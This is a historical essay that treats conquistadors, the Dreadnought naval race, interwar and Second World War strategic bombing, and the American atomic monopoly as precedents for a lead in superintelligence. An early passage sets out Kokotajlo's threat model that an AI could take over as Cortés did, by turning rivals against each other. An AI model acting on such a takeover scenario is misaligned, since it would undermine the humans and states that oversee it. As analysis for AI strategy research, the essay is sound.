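Headrick largely agrees with Sharman about the earlier period. He attributes the British conquest of India more to tactics and organisation than to weapons, and the Portuguese failure in Africa to disease. Even at Omdurman, two thirds of Kitchener's soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese. Sharman's evidence therefore leaves mostly intact the case that technology was decisive in the industrial era, but it seriously weakens arguments that take the sixteenth century as their model.

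*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares superintelligence with the conquistadors. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, according to Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, published by AI Impacts. By the final siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and smallpox had already killed an emperor and a large part of the population. The conquest owed as much to civil war and disease as to superior weapons.

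Kokotajlo thinks that makes the precedent more worrying. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and gone home. The Spanish were also experienced in conquest and good at turning their enemies against each other, so an AI might not need miraculous weapons to do something similar. Kokotajlo answered the familiar objection about disease by saying that it did not help Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period. That is a fair reply, although Albuquerque took ports and did not conquer the large Asian states.

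The Spanish did much worse against opponents who had time to adapt. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback and stayed independent until the 1880s, and Headrick describes similar resistance on the grasslands of North and South America. A great power facing a rival with superintelligence would start with far more resources than the Mapuche had, including its own laboratories, chip supplies and spies.

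The industrial conquests are a better comparison for superintelligence as Hendrycks and his co-authors describe it, which is a way to speed up all military innovation rather than one new weapon. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. If the same happened across every military technology, a three-year lead would be worth thirty years of ordinary progress, the time that separates the muzzle-loading rifles of the American Civil War from the Maxim gun and the magazine rifle. An army would still have to build the new weapons and learn to use them before its rival caught up. Kitchener's generation took much longer than three years to build and learn to use theirs.

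Neither the Aztecs nor the Mahdists could harm their invaders' homelands, as a nuclear-armed state can. Hendrycks and colleagues account for this difference by distinguishing "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn it. Only a strategic monopoly would leave a nuclear-armed rival as unable to strike back at the attacker's homeland as the Aztecs were.

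## HMS Dreadnought and the naval race with Germany, 1904–1918

From 1889 British governments followed the two-power standard, under which the Royal Navy was to have at least as many battleships as the next two navies combined. By 1904 this was becoming very expensive. Admiral Sir John Fisher became First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, that October. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, he got the post because no other senior admiral promised to cut spending. Two years later the navy had HMS *Dreadnought*, which outclassed every other battleship, including Britain's own.

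A typical battleship of 1900 had four 12-inch guns and an assortment of smaller ones. Its piston engines could drive it at 15 to 18 knots, but running them at full speed for long risked a breakdown. HMS *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to the same side. It was also the first battleship with steam turbines, which let it sustain almost 21 knots, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Having heavy guns of only one size made it easier to hit a distant target. Gunners corrected their aim by watching the splashes, and when guns of several sizes fired together, they could not tell which size of gun had made which splash.

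Portsmouth Dockyard laid Dreadnought's keel in October 1905, launched the hull in February 1906 and finished the ship that December. (1914-1918-online dates the keel to February 1906, but that was the month of the launch.) A large warship normally took two years. The dockyard saved time by using guns and turrets meant for other ships. Sir William White, a former head of naval design, suspected that the official cost of £1.68 million left out parts ordered under earlier budgets. World War 1 Naval Combat's *Dreadnought Class Battleship* gives £1,785,683, roughly a fifth more than the last British battleships of the older type, which cost about £1.5 million each. Dreadnought could fire twice as many 12-inch guns at once as those ships.

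### What Fisher claimed

Fisher wrote to King Edward VII in the autumn of 1907 that "Germany has been paralysed by the 'Dreadnought'", in a letter he later printed in *Memories* (1919). He said the German Admiralty now thought its whole battle fleet useless for lack of gun power. Germany had laid down no dreadnoughts by March 1907, and probably none by May, while Britain had ten built or building, including three battlecruisers, which were faster ships with big guns and thinner armour. Germany would also have to spend £12.5 million on deepening its harbours and enlarging the Kiel Canal, which joins the Baltic to the North Sea. Fisher added that the British navy was four times as strong as the German one and would stay so.

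Fisher's claim was about a head start and a rival's costs, not that one ship would make Britain supreme for ever. The head start was real, but the letter was already out of date, because German yards had laid down four dreadnoughts between June and August 1907. Of Britain's ten, only *Dreadnought* was finished. Fisher exaggerated the lead further in his memoirs, where he wrote that Britain had seven dreadnoughts "ready for battle" in May 1907.

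Fisher wanted to use the lead while it lasted. He urged the king to "Copenhagen" the German fleet at Kiel, that is, to seize it in peacetime without warning, much as Nelson had attacked the Danish fleet in 1801. He thought war with Germany was certain and that Germany would only get stronger. The declining state in Powell's model of preventive war reasons the same way. Fisher's proposal was the only plan for making the temporary lead permanent, and Britain never adopted it.

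Critics argued instead that Fisher had erased Britain's large lead in older battleships, which had taken decades to build up. If only dreadnoughts now counted, Germany could start again almost level with Britain.

### How Germany caught up

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, wanted a fleet so strong that Britain would risk too much by fighting it, even if Britain won, but he had never planned to match the Royal Navy ship for ship. *Dreadnought* made his fleet more expensive, but he kept to his plan. A navy law of 1906 added six large cruisers and came with money for bigger battleships and a wider Kiel Canal. A second law, in 1908, cut the age at which Germany replaced its battleships from 25 years to 20, so its yards would start four big ships a year until 1911.

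The first German dreadnought, *Nassau*, entered service on 1 October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*. That lag was shorter than the 49 months the Soviet Union later took to copy the atomic bomb. *Nassau* had twelve 11-inch guns and, like *Dreadnought*, could fire eight to one side. It still had piston engines and was slightly slower than *Dreadnought*. Germany did not have a battleship with turbines until 1912.

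Germany copied Dreadnought quickly, partly because the idea was already public. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had published a plan for a British battleship with twelve 12-inch guns. Germany also had the industry to make heavy guns and armour, above all at the Krupp works in Essen. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli use the German response as an example of how easily rivals could copy weapons in that period.

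Germany did not finish widening the Kiel Canal until June 1914, and before then its dreadnoughts had to sail round Denmark to get between the North Sea and the Baltic. Fisher had foreseen this problem for Germany, but he was wrong to think that deeper German harbours would let British battleships in to attack. Mines and coastal guns kept them out during the war.

### The panic of 1909

In late 1908 the Admiralty learned that Germany had promised the contracts for two big ships months before the official date. It had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912, but now feared it would have 17, or even 21, against Britain's 18. When the news became public, campaigners took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill led the ministers who wanted fewer, but the government ordered eight ships in 1909, up from two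 the year before.

Germany had ten ships in the spring of 1912. Lloyd George had dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip", and several historians have suspected that the Admiralty exaggerated the threat to get money. Seligmann makes a good case that the officers believed the threat was real. The British naval attaché in Berlin repeatedly reported the early contracts. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms firm Vickers, went to Danzig, where the Schichau shipyard refused to let him in. He walked out on the ice in front of the yard and saw that work had begun on a battleship whose contract was not due until April. He also reported that Krupp was buying unusual amounts of nickel, an ingredient of armour plate. Vickers stood to profit from a bigger British programme, but Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised the contracts early, to get a better price,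 he said.

The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. Its intelligence director thought Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year and complete each in 30 to 36 months. German yards took 36 to 40 months, because the German navy office kept changing designs and the Krupp-Dillinger combine, which had a near-monopoly on armour plate, delivered late. British officers had seen the new workshops and building slips, but they knew much less about the delays.

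### Keeping ahead in numbers

Britain lost its technical lead in under three years but kept its lead in numbers. When *Nassau* entered service, Britain already had seven dreadnoughts and battlecruisers. At the outbreak of war in 1914 it had 29 and Germany had 17, according to 1914-1918-online. The gap had doubled from six ships to twelve, although the ratio had fallen from 7:1 to 1.7:1. The eight ships Britain ordered in 1909, in response to a false alarm, accounted for two thirds of its 1914 lead.

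Britain kept its lead mainly because it had more money to spend. The panic over German shipbuilding led directly to Lloyd George's "people's budget" of 1909, which raised taxes on the rich to pay for both warships and old-age pensions. By 1913 Britain was spending about twice as much on its navy as Germany, which also had to fund one of the largest armies in Europe. That year Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that he could accept a ratio of sixteen British battleships to ten German ones.

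Britain could bring its best ships home because it was allied with Japan, which had destroyed much of the Russian fleet in 1905, and its relations with France had improved. Fisher liked to cite the American naval writer Alfred Mahan, who calculated that 88 per cent of Britain's naval guns were pointed at Germany. But Britain could no longer afford the two-power standard. In 1912 Churchill, by then the minister in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would aim for a 60 per cent superiority over Germany alone.

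### Mines, torpedoes and Jutland

Fisher himself doubted that battleships had much of a future. In May 1904 he wrote to a group of advisers: "what is the use of Battleships as we have hitherto known them? NONE!" At one time only another battleship could sink a battleship, but now a torpedo boat or submarine could do it for a fraction of the price. That January he had told the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, that within a few years no fleet could stay in the Mediterranean or the English Channel.

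He was about half right. In September 1914 a single German submarine sank three old British cruisers in just over an hour, killing nearly 1,500 men. A month later a mine off the Irish coast sank *Audacious*, a year-old dreadnought. Britain's main force, the Grand Fleet, temporarily retreated from its base at Scapa Flow in Orkney, which had no proper defences against submarines. *Dreadnought* sank only one enemy vessel in the war, a submarine it rammed in March 1915.

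The Royal Navy had traditionally blockaded an enemy by waiting outside its ports, but this had become far too dangerous, so it closed the two exits from the North Sea, at the Strait of Dover and between Scotland and Norway. Cruisers and armed liners did most of the work of stopping merchant ships, but they could do it only because the Grand Fleet was there to deal with any German battleships that came after them. Seligmann and Morgan-Owen, in *Evolution or Revolution?*, describe the blockade as an improvised wartime policy. They accept the foreign secretary Sir Edward Grey's account that Britain was trying to get as much blockade as it could without a break with the United States.

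The British and German fleets met at full strength only once, off Jutland in Denmark on 31 May 1916. Britain had 37 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers there and Germany had 21. The Germans sank more ships, 14 against 11, and killed more than twice as many men. Three British battlecruisers blew up, including *Invincible*, the first of the type that Fisher had preferred to battleships. But the German fleet twice turned away from the British line to save itself. When German destroyers fired torpedoes to cover the second retreat, the British commander, Sir John Jellicoe, turned away too and lost touch with the enemy. Although he had almost twice as many big ships, he would not risk them against torpedoes for the chance of a complete victory.

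The German commander, Reinhard Scheer, told the Kaiser afterwards that a fleet battle could not force Britain to make peace, and that submarines should attack its trade instead. Germany had already sunk merchant ships without warning in 1915, but restricted the practice after American protests. It resumed unrestricted attacks in February 1917. In April its submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, and the British government feared the country would run out of food. The submarines could attack trade without fighting Britain's dreadnoughts, and they came closer to defeating Britain than the German battle fleet did. Convoys reduced the losses, and the campaign also helped bring the United States into the war against Germany.

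Britain's larger fleet let it keep its own trade routes open, move millions of soldiers by sea and cut Germany off from most overseas trade. The German battleships spent most of the war in harbour, and their crews scuttled many of them at Scapa Flow in 1919. Britain's naval advantage was still well short of decisive, because it could not defeat Germany without four years of fighting on land and several powerful allies.

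### Did Britain have to go first?

Historians disagree about what Fisher was trying to do. Arthur Marder, who wrote the standard history in the 1960s, thought Fisher built *Dreadnought* to prepare a complacent navy for war with Germany. From the late 1970s, revisionists led by Jon Sumida and later Nicholas Lambert argued that Fisher was more worried about money, France and Russia than about Germany. They say he wanted to stop building battleships, defend the British coast with submarines and torpedo boats, and protect the empire with battlecruisers.

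Ross develops this view in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*. The 1905–06 programme had only one battleship but four large cruisers, one of which the Admiralty later dropped. Ross thinks Fisher meant the battleship to demonstrate turbines and single-calibre guns, and so win over people who would not yet trust them in a cruiser. Fisher then had it built so fast that it was ready about two years before the first battlecruiser. When the Admiralty had to choose what to order next, only *Dreadnought* of the two designs had been tried, and a committee Fisher had picked recommended more battleships.

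Critics reply that the revisionists rely too much on what Fisher said. He told different people different things, and Seligmann and Morgan-Owen prefer to judge him by what the navy built. Seligmann's *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory* objects that revisionists dismiss inconvenient documents as a smokescreen and treat gaps in the record as evidence that documents were destroyed. *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* also casts doubt on the supposed threat from France and Russia, finding that British naval intelligence had a low opinion of both fleets. In 1900 the director of naval intelligence called the Russian navy "an artificial production".

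It is easier to show that Fisher wanted to save money than that he wanted a revolution. In an article for the website Navy General Board, the naval historian Matthew Wright cites a policy summary that Fisher compiled in January 1907, which presents good value as the ship's main advantage. Fisher had also cut the navy's budget in his first years in office.

Foreign competition is a weaker justification for building *Dreadnought* than it first appears. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, Japan laid down *Satsuma* in 1905 with plans for twelve 12-inch guns, but could get only enough barrels for four and used 10-inch guns for the rest. The United States did not lay down its first two dreadnoughts until December 1906, and took until early 1910 to finish them. The historian John Brooks therefore argues that Britain should have kept improving its older type of battleship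 until another country made the first move, then overtaken it, since Britain could build faster than anyone else. Ross objects that Brooks leaves out the battlecruisers, which would have made slow, older battleships a poor investment anyway. That is a fair point about the design, but it doesn't answer Brooks's argument about timing, because Fisher could have delayed the battlecruisers too.

The political scientist Leo Blanken and the economist Jason Lepore have a general model of this choice. *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (Blanken, Lepore and Stephen Rodriguez, 2017) explains the reasoning without the mathematics. A leading power that introduces a new weapon gains an advantage until rivals copy it, but the rivals also get the weapon sooner and avoid much of the cost of research. If the leader is comfortably ahead, the extra advantage is worth little, and it does better to keep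 the design in reserve. If a rival is close behind, the advantage is worth more, and the leader should introduce the weapon.

Despite its title, the paper's main example is the submarine. Sir Arthur Wilson, the admiral in charge of naval equipment, explained in 1901 that Britain could not stop others inventing submarines, "but we can avoid doing anything to encourage it". The navy had tested a promising design in about 1879, found that it worked and quietly dropped it, and did the same with later ones. Wilson thought this had delayed the submarine by about twenty years, but he was not a neutral judge of his own policy, and nobody can know how soon other countries would have built good submarines if Britain had led the way. The Admiralty gave up the policy in 1901 because rivals were building submarines anyway, and by 1914 Britain had more of them than Germany.

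Under the model, Britain seems to have had reason to wait in 1905, because it was well ahead and its position was improving. The Admiralty did wait with the next design. In December 1905, two months after work began on *Dreadnought*, its designers sketched a ship with the same number of big guns and similar armour that could reach 24 knots. A committee rejected it, partly because three would cost as much as four *Dreadnoughts*. Wright found that the members also did not want to make *Dreadnought* obsolete "until we possess sufficient superiority" in modern ships.

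Holding back a weapon works only if the leading country controls the people who can build it. Blanken and his co-authors worry that the American government has little control over the private firms developing AI, and contrast this with the Victorian navy, which they say could largely control its shipyards. The navy could largely control the royal dockyards, but it had much less control over private ones. In January 1904 Fisher wrote that he hoped the shipbuilder Armstrong would build his new cruiser as a speculation, so that "all the world will bid for it". Armstrong began a dreadnought for Brazil in April 1907, before Germany had laid down any. Brazil commissioned it in January 1910, three months after Germany's first dreadnought, *Nassau*, entered service.

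## Strategic bombing from Douhet to the end of the Second World War, 1917–1945

In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet calculated that a thousand bombers would cost about as much as one dreadnought. In one flight they could drop 2,000 tons of bombs, slightly more than the weight of shells thirty British battleships could fire in ten full broadsides. They could also pass over the enemy's fleet and army and hit the cities behind them.

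Strategic bombing means attacking a country's cities, industry and railways from the air, rather than its forces at the front. In 1921 there was little experience of it. German aeroplanes made 52 raids on Britain in the year from May 1917 and killed 836 people, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), a page on the British government's history blog. The theorists predicted that the country that struck first and hardest would win without a long land war. They did not predict that one country would have a monopoly on bombers, since several powers already had them.

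This depended on the further claims that defenders could not stop the bombers and that a bombed country would collapse within days or weeks, because its people would panic or its industry would stop.

Douhet supported the first claim with arithmetic. If an air force can reach twenty targets and the defenders do not know which one it will attack, they need a force equal to the attacker's at each, or twenty times as many aircraft in total. Douhet also thought anti-aircraft guns were a waste of money. He concluded that a country should accept whatever damage the enemy did and concentrate on inflicting more.

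For the second claim, Douhet assumed that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary material or poison gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. Ten tons would therefore cover a circle 500 metres across. The bombs would weigh 20 tons with their casings, which ten aircraft could carry. If half of a thousand bombers flew each day, they could destroy fifty such areas. Douhet expected the people to rise up and demand peace before their army and navy had mobilised.

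Douhet did not expect the advantage to be permanent. He wrote that the first country with an independent air force would be superior "at least until other nations follow her example". But if wars lasted only days, a short lead would be enough to win one.

### Morale or industry

Sir Hugh Trenchard, who commanded the British bombers that raided Germany in 1918 and led the Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, also expected bombing to work mainly through its effect on morale. He reported after the war that the moral effect of bombing was twenty times the material effect, though he had no real measurements to support this ratio. But he wanted to aim at factories, docks and railways, and expected fear to keep the workers at home. In 1928 he wrote that bombing a city solely to terrorise its people was illegitimate.

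The American general Billy Mitchell is often grouped with Douhet and Trenchard, but he was more interested in defeating enemy aircraft and sinking ships. His airmen sank the captured German battleship *Ostfriesland* in a 1921 test. The strategist Bernard Brodie, quoted in the introduction to the 1983 edition of Douhet's book, called Mitchell's thinking "tactical rather than strategic".

In the 1930s, instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained its air officers, worked out a plan for attacking industry. They saw a modern economy as a web in which a few industries, such as electric power, support all the others. Bombers would fly by day so their crews could see these targets, and in tight formations that could defend themselves without fighter escorts. Douhet's theories were crucial at the School, according to *Dino Ferrari*, UBC Press's page on his English translator.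 But the instructors expected to win mainly by stopping production, while Douhet and Trenchard relied on fear.

### The British forecasts

Stanley Baldwin warned the House of Commons in his 1932 speech *A Fear for the Future* that "the bomber will always get through". The defenders of a large town would have to search from ten to hundreds of cubic miles of air, some of it full of cloud. The only defence, he said, was to "kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy". The history blog Airminded points out that Baldwin, who had been prime minister and would be again, was not prime minister when he gave the speech.

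Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) calls Baldwin's speech one of the most misunderstood of its kind, because the debate was about disarmament. Baldwin wanted to abolish air forces if there was a way to stop countries from turning airliners into bombers. Unlike Douhet, he expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation rather than give one side a quick victory.

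The Air Staff, the RAF's planners, had already estimated how many casualties bombing would cause. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy (1950), explains the method. In the First World War, Germany dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties, 1,413 of them fatal, a rate of 16 casualties per ton. In London, the rate was 52 per ton in sixteen night raids and 121 in two day raids. The Air Staff settled on 50 per ton for crowded cities and assumed that a third of the casualties would die. Officials then multiplied 50 by the tonnage that an enemy might drop, which rose from an estimated 75 tons a day in 1922 to 644 in 1937.

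In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war, estimated that sixty days of attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. By then most senior civil servants no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton of bombs came from, according to *The Expected Consequences*, another of Titmuss's chapters. Raids on Barcelona in March 1938 seemed to confirm the figure, because 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, or about 72 per ton. The Ministry of Health calculated that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, and in April 1939 it sent local authorities a million burial forms. A committee of London psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

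Germany benefited from these fears without having to bomb Britain. Winston Churchill later wrote that any minister thinking of a quarrel with Hitler had to picture "frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter" in London. Such fear was one reason Britain gave way over Czechoslovakia at Munich in September 1938. That month General Hellmuth Felmy, whose bombers would have made the attack, reported that they could not defeat Britain from bases in Germany.

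The Blitz, the main German bombing campaign, lasted from September 1940 to May 1941 and killed a little more than 40,000 people. The figures below come from a third chapter by Titmuss, *Arithmetic of Stress*, and include the later attacks with flying bombs and rockets.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
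| Heaviest attack on London in one day | 3,500 tons | 1,184 tons, by Germany's own claim |

At 50 casualties per ton, the casualties forecast in 1937 would have required about 36,000 tons of bombs. Germany dropped roughly twice that weight over the whole war but killed a tenth as many people as forecast.

The Air Staff could have made a much better forecast from the same evidence. The national average for the First World War, 16 casualties per ton, was almost exactly the rate in British cities in 1940–41. The London figures came from only eighteen raids, and one of them, on 13 June 1917, killed 162 people and injured 432. But shelters and evacuation helped keep the later rate down, so the close match is partly luck.

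Mass panic did not happen either. Psychiatrists found their consulting rooms deserted, as The Spectator (1950) noted in a review of Titmuss's book. Planners had paid much less attention to homelessness, which was far more common than death or injury. For every civilian killed, 35 lost the use of their homes, at least temporarily.

By a rough estimate from Titmuss's averages, the 20 tons of bombs that Douhet thought would destroy everything in a circle 500 metres across would have destroyed about 200 houses in a British city and killed 80 to 100 people. Douhet expected more destruction partly because he assumed bombers would use poison gas, which neither side dropped on the other's cities.

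### Chain Home and the control of fighters

Douhet and Baldwin both assumed that defenders could not know where the bombers were. This stopped being true a few years after Baldwin's speech. In 1935 the physicist Robert Watson-Watt and his colleagues were trying to show that radio waves would not work as a death ray, and found that aircraft reflected the waves well enough to be located. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, traces how Britain developed this discovery into an early-warning system called Chain Home, which had about twenty stations on the south and east coasts by the outbreak of war.

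Each station sent out radio pulses with a wavelength of about 12 metres. Operators calculated an aircraft's distance from the time the echo took to return, and estimated its direction and height by comparing the signals from different aerials. They could detect a large formation about 100 miles away but often missed low-flying aircraft, so the RAF added a second set of stations, Chain Home Low. Both sets faced out to sea, so once raiders crossed the coast, volunteers in the Observer Corps tracked them by eye and ear.

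The warning was useful only if it reached the fighter pilots in time. Operators telephoned their readings to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters near London, where staff compared reports from neighbouring stations and worked out a single track for each raid. They passed the tracks to regional headquarters, called groups, where a controller chose which squadrons to send up. A controller at a local sector station then guided the pilots by radio until they could see the enemy.

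Sir Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, could therefore keep his aircraft on the ground until a raid approached, then send them where they were needed. He did not have to station a full force at every possible target, so Douhet's multiplication by twenty no longer applied. Faster fighters also helped, with the Spitfire able to fly roughly 100 miles an hour faster than the Heinkel 111, one of the main German bombers. The two radar chains had cost about £5 million by the end of 1940, half the price of a battleship.

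Between July and October 1940 the Luftwaffe, the German air force, lost about 1,900 aircraft and Britain's Fighter Command about 1,000. Germany failed to win control of the air over southern England and gave up its plan to invade. It turned increasingly to bombing at night, when British fighters could rarely find the bombers until they carried good radar in 1941. Baldwin was largely right that the bomber would get through at night, but the bombers could not do enough damage to make Britain surrender.

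Germany had better radar sets than Britain when the war began. Its Freya radar, ready by 1938, used shorter wavelengths and located aircraft more accurately. In December 1939 a Freya detected 22 British bombers near Wilhelmshaven, and German fighters destroyed about half of them. By the index Brow uses, Germany also had 17 per cent of the world's military and industrial capacity in 1940, compared with Britain's 9 per cent.

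Germany had no strong reason before the war to build a national air-defence system because Hitler and his planners expected to win short, offensive wars. They therefore gave navigation and other uses of radar as much priority as early warning, and units relied on their own sets without central control. The British remembered the raids of 1917–18 and concentrated on defence against air attack.

German intelligence also failed to understand Chain Home. In the summer of 1939 the Germans sent an airship to listen for British radar signals, but the mission failed. Brow gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile. One is that the airship's receivers were set for the short wavelengths of German radar. The other is that the Germans did detect the 12-metre waves, but General Wolfgang Martini could not believe that the British used them for radar. In July 1940 a Luftwaffe intelligence survey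 of British air strength did not mention the radar stations.

Once the RAF began to bomb Germany in earnest, the Germans linked their own radar to fighters and guns. Britain's advantage had lasted about nine months by Brow's estimate, long enough to keep the country in the war. He attributes it to how the British organised their defences, since the Germans had the better equipment.

### The bombing of Germany

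The RAF also lost so many aircraft to German defences that it gave up daylight raids on German industry. At night its crews could seldom find a factory. In 1941 the civil servant David Butt studied their photographs and found that only a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The RAF then began bombing whole cities.

In July and August 1943 its raids on Hamburg started a firestorm and destroyed about a third of the city's houses. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), the American government's study of the results of the bombing, quoted German estimates of 60,000 to 100,000 dead. Later historians put the figure at just under 40,000. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that the war might end quickly if such attacks continued. No later city raid caused the same shock. Until the autumn of 1944, production in bombed cities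 usually recovered within a few weeks, partly because most factories were on the outskirts.

The Americans tried the Tactical School's method on the factories at Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's ball bearings. On 17 August 1943 they lost 36 of the 200 bombers that attacked the town. On 14 October they lost 62 of 228, and another 138 came back damaged. At the October rate, a crew would have had little better than a one-in-four chance of returning from four such raids, and a full tour was 25 missions. The Americans stopped sending unescorted bombers deep into Germany. The Germans dispersed the industry, drew on their stocks and redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

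Daylight bombing recovered because of a new fighter, the P-51 Mustang, which arrived in December 1943 and could escort bombers deep into Germany. Commanders also told the escorts to attack German fighters at every opportunity instead of mainly protecting the bombers. The Americans claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 German fighters in each of the first three months of 1944. Such claims are usually too high, but by the spring the Luftwaffe had lost too many experienced pilots to resist effectively. German air generals said they had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the Normandy landings in June.

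The theorists expected bombers to win control of the air by destroying aircraft on the ground and in the factories. But German factories delivered nearly 40,000 aircraft in 1944, up from about 15,600 in 1942. The bombers helped win control of the air mainly by drawing German fighters into battle with the escorts.

Total German arms output also roughly tripled under Speer between early 1942 and 1944. German industry had a lot of unused capacity, since many factories worked only a single shift. Output might have risen even more without the bombing, but the collapse that the Tactical School hoped for did not come until the last months of the war.

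The Allies attacked Germany's fuel and transport. In May 1944 they began bombing the plants that made oil from coal, and the plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Repair crews kept restarting the largest plant, Leuna, so the Allies attacked it 22 times and dropped more than 18,000 tons of bombs on it. The fuel shortage forced the Luftwaffe to cut pilot training. In early 1945 the Red Army overran a force of 1,200 German tanks that had no petrol.

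Attacks on railways and canals did even more damage to the economy. The number of wagons loaded each week on German railways fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in the first week of March 1945, and most of the country ran out of coal. The instructors at the Tactical School had been right that some industries support all the others, but it was hard to know in advance which ones to bomb. Allied planners spared the power stations because they thought the Germans could easily switch electricity from one region to another. The Survey found this was wrong and that losing the power stations would have seriously harmed war production.

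The Survey estimated that the bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany and left 7.5 million homeless. The British and American air forces lost nearly 160,000 men.

### Was the bombing decisive?

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that "Allied air power was decisive in the war in Western Europe," a judgment that covered everything aircraft did, including helping to sink submarines and supporting the armies. In 2009 an American airmen's association republished the report as *Airpower Was Decisive*. Air power was one part of a plan that relied on invasion, which would have been unnecessary if the bombers had given the Allies enough power to impose their will on Germany.

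Bombing still contributed heavily to Germany's defeat. The Normandy landings would have been far more dangerous if the Luftwaffe had been at full strength. Bombing also led Germany to keep most of its fighters and thousands of anti-aircraft guns away from the eastern front, where the Red Army inflicted most of Germany's military deaths. According to the Survey, economic collapse would have forced the German armies to stop fighting effectively within a few months. This is plausible, but nobody can test it, because Allied armies overran the front before the full effects of the collapse reached it.

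The evidence on morale is worse for Douhet's theory. The Survey's researchers questioned a cross-section of people in western and southern Germany and found that bombing had made them lose faith in victory and want peace. Most workers kept working anyway, and in a police state they had little power to force the government to surrender.

The political scientist Robert Pape studied more than thirty air campaigns in *Bombing to Win* (1996) and concluded that bombing civilians rarely coerces a government. He argues that states will accept great suffering for aims they care about, and that people under attack are more likely to concentrate on surviving than to revolt. In his view, bombing works better when it helps convince a government that its armed forces cannot hold the disputed territory. The attacks on fuel and transport did weaken the German army, but they did not persuade Hitler to give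 up.

The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 on the day German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, after Germany threatened to do the same to Utrecht. A translator's note in the 1942 English edition of Douhet says that bombing had broken the will to resist of Poland, the Netherlands, France and several other countries, much as he predicted. But the German army was invading all of them at the same time, so these cases don't show that bombing alone could force a surrender.

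Airmen replied that nobody had given the theory a fair trial, because the Allies started with too few aircraft. The RAF dropped only 46,000 tons of bombs in 1941, while the Allies dropped 481,400 tons on Germany in the second half of 1944. Commanders also diverted American replacements to North Africa in 1942 and used the whole bomber force to prepare for the Normandy landings. Bombs were also inaccurate, a problem that guided weapons had greatly reduced by the 1991 Gulf War. A larger force that attacked oil earlier would therefore probably have shortened the war.

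The original prediction was that a modest force would win quickly, so a shortage of bombers does not excuse its failure. A raid on Cologne by a thousand RAF bombers on a single night in May 1942 killed fewer than 500 people. In November 1943 Sir Arthur Harris, the head of the RAF's bombers, told Churchill that the Allies could wreck Berlin if the Americans joined in. He predicted that they would lose 400 to 500 aircraft and that Germany would lose the war as a result. The Americans did not join in until March 1944. By the end of that month the RAF had lost about 500 bombers in raids on Berlin, and Germany was still fighting. German defences, which Douhet had said could not work, also caused part of the shortage of bombers.

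Japan is a harder case for Pape, because it surrendered in August 1945 before the Allies had invaded its main islands. American fire raids had burned large parts of most Japanese cities, and one attack on Tokyo in March had killed perhaps 100,000 people. Pape argues that Japan surrendered mainly because the naval blockade and the Soviet invasion of Manchuria convinced its leaders that they could not defend the country. Other historians give more weight to the bombing, especially the two atomic bombs. Even so, the United States had fought for about two and a half years before it captured the islands from which its bombers could reach Tokyo, and it had sunk most of the Japanese navy and merchant fleet by the time Japan surrendered.

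## The American atomic monopoly and its end, 1945–1955

The air forces of the Second World War needed thousands of bombers to do the damage that Douhet had expected from a few hundred. On 6 August 1945 a single American aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with one atomic bomb, and for the next four years no other country had such a weapon.

Officials in Washington urgently wanted to know how long the monopoly would last. Almost everyone got the answer wrong, even though only one rival mattered, the Soviet Union, and the forecasters already knew how to build the weapon. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, thinks these two facts made the question much easier than predicting the arrival of AGI.

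### The forecasts

General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. In three months he gave three different estimates of how long another country would need to build one. In September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need three years to master the science and five years of major effort to solve the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how much secrecy it gave up. In November he told the Senate that a completely secret Soviet programme would probably take 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter".

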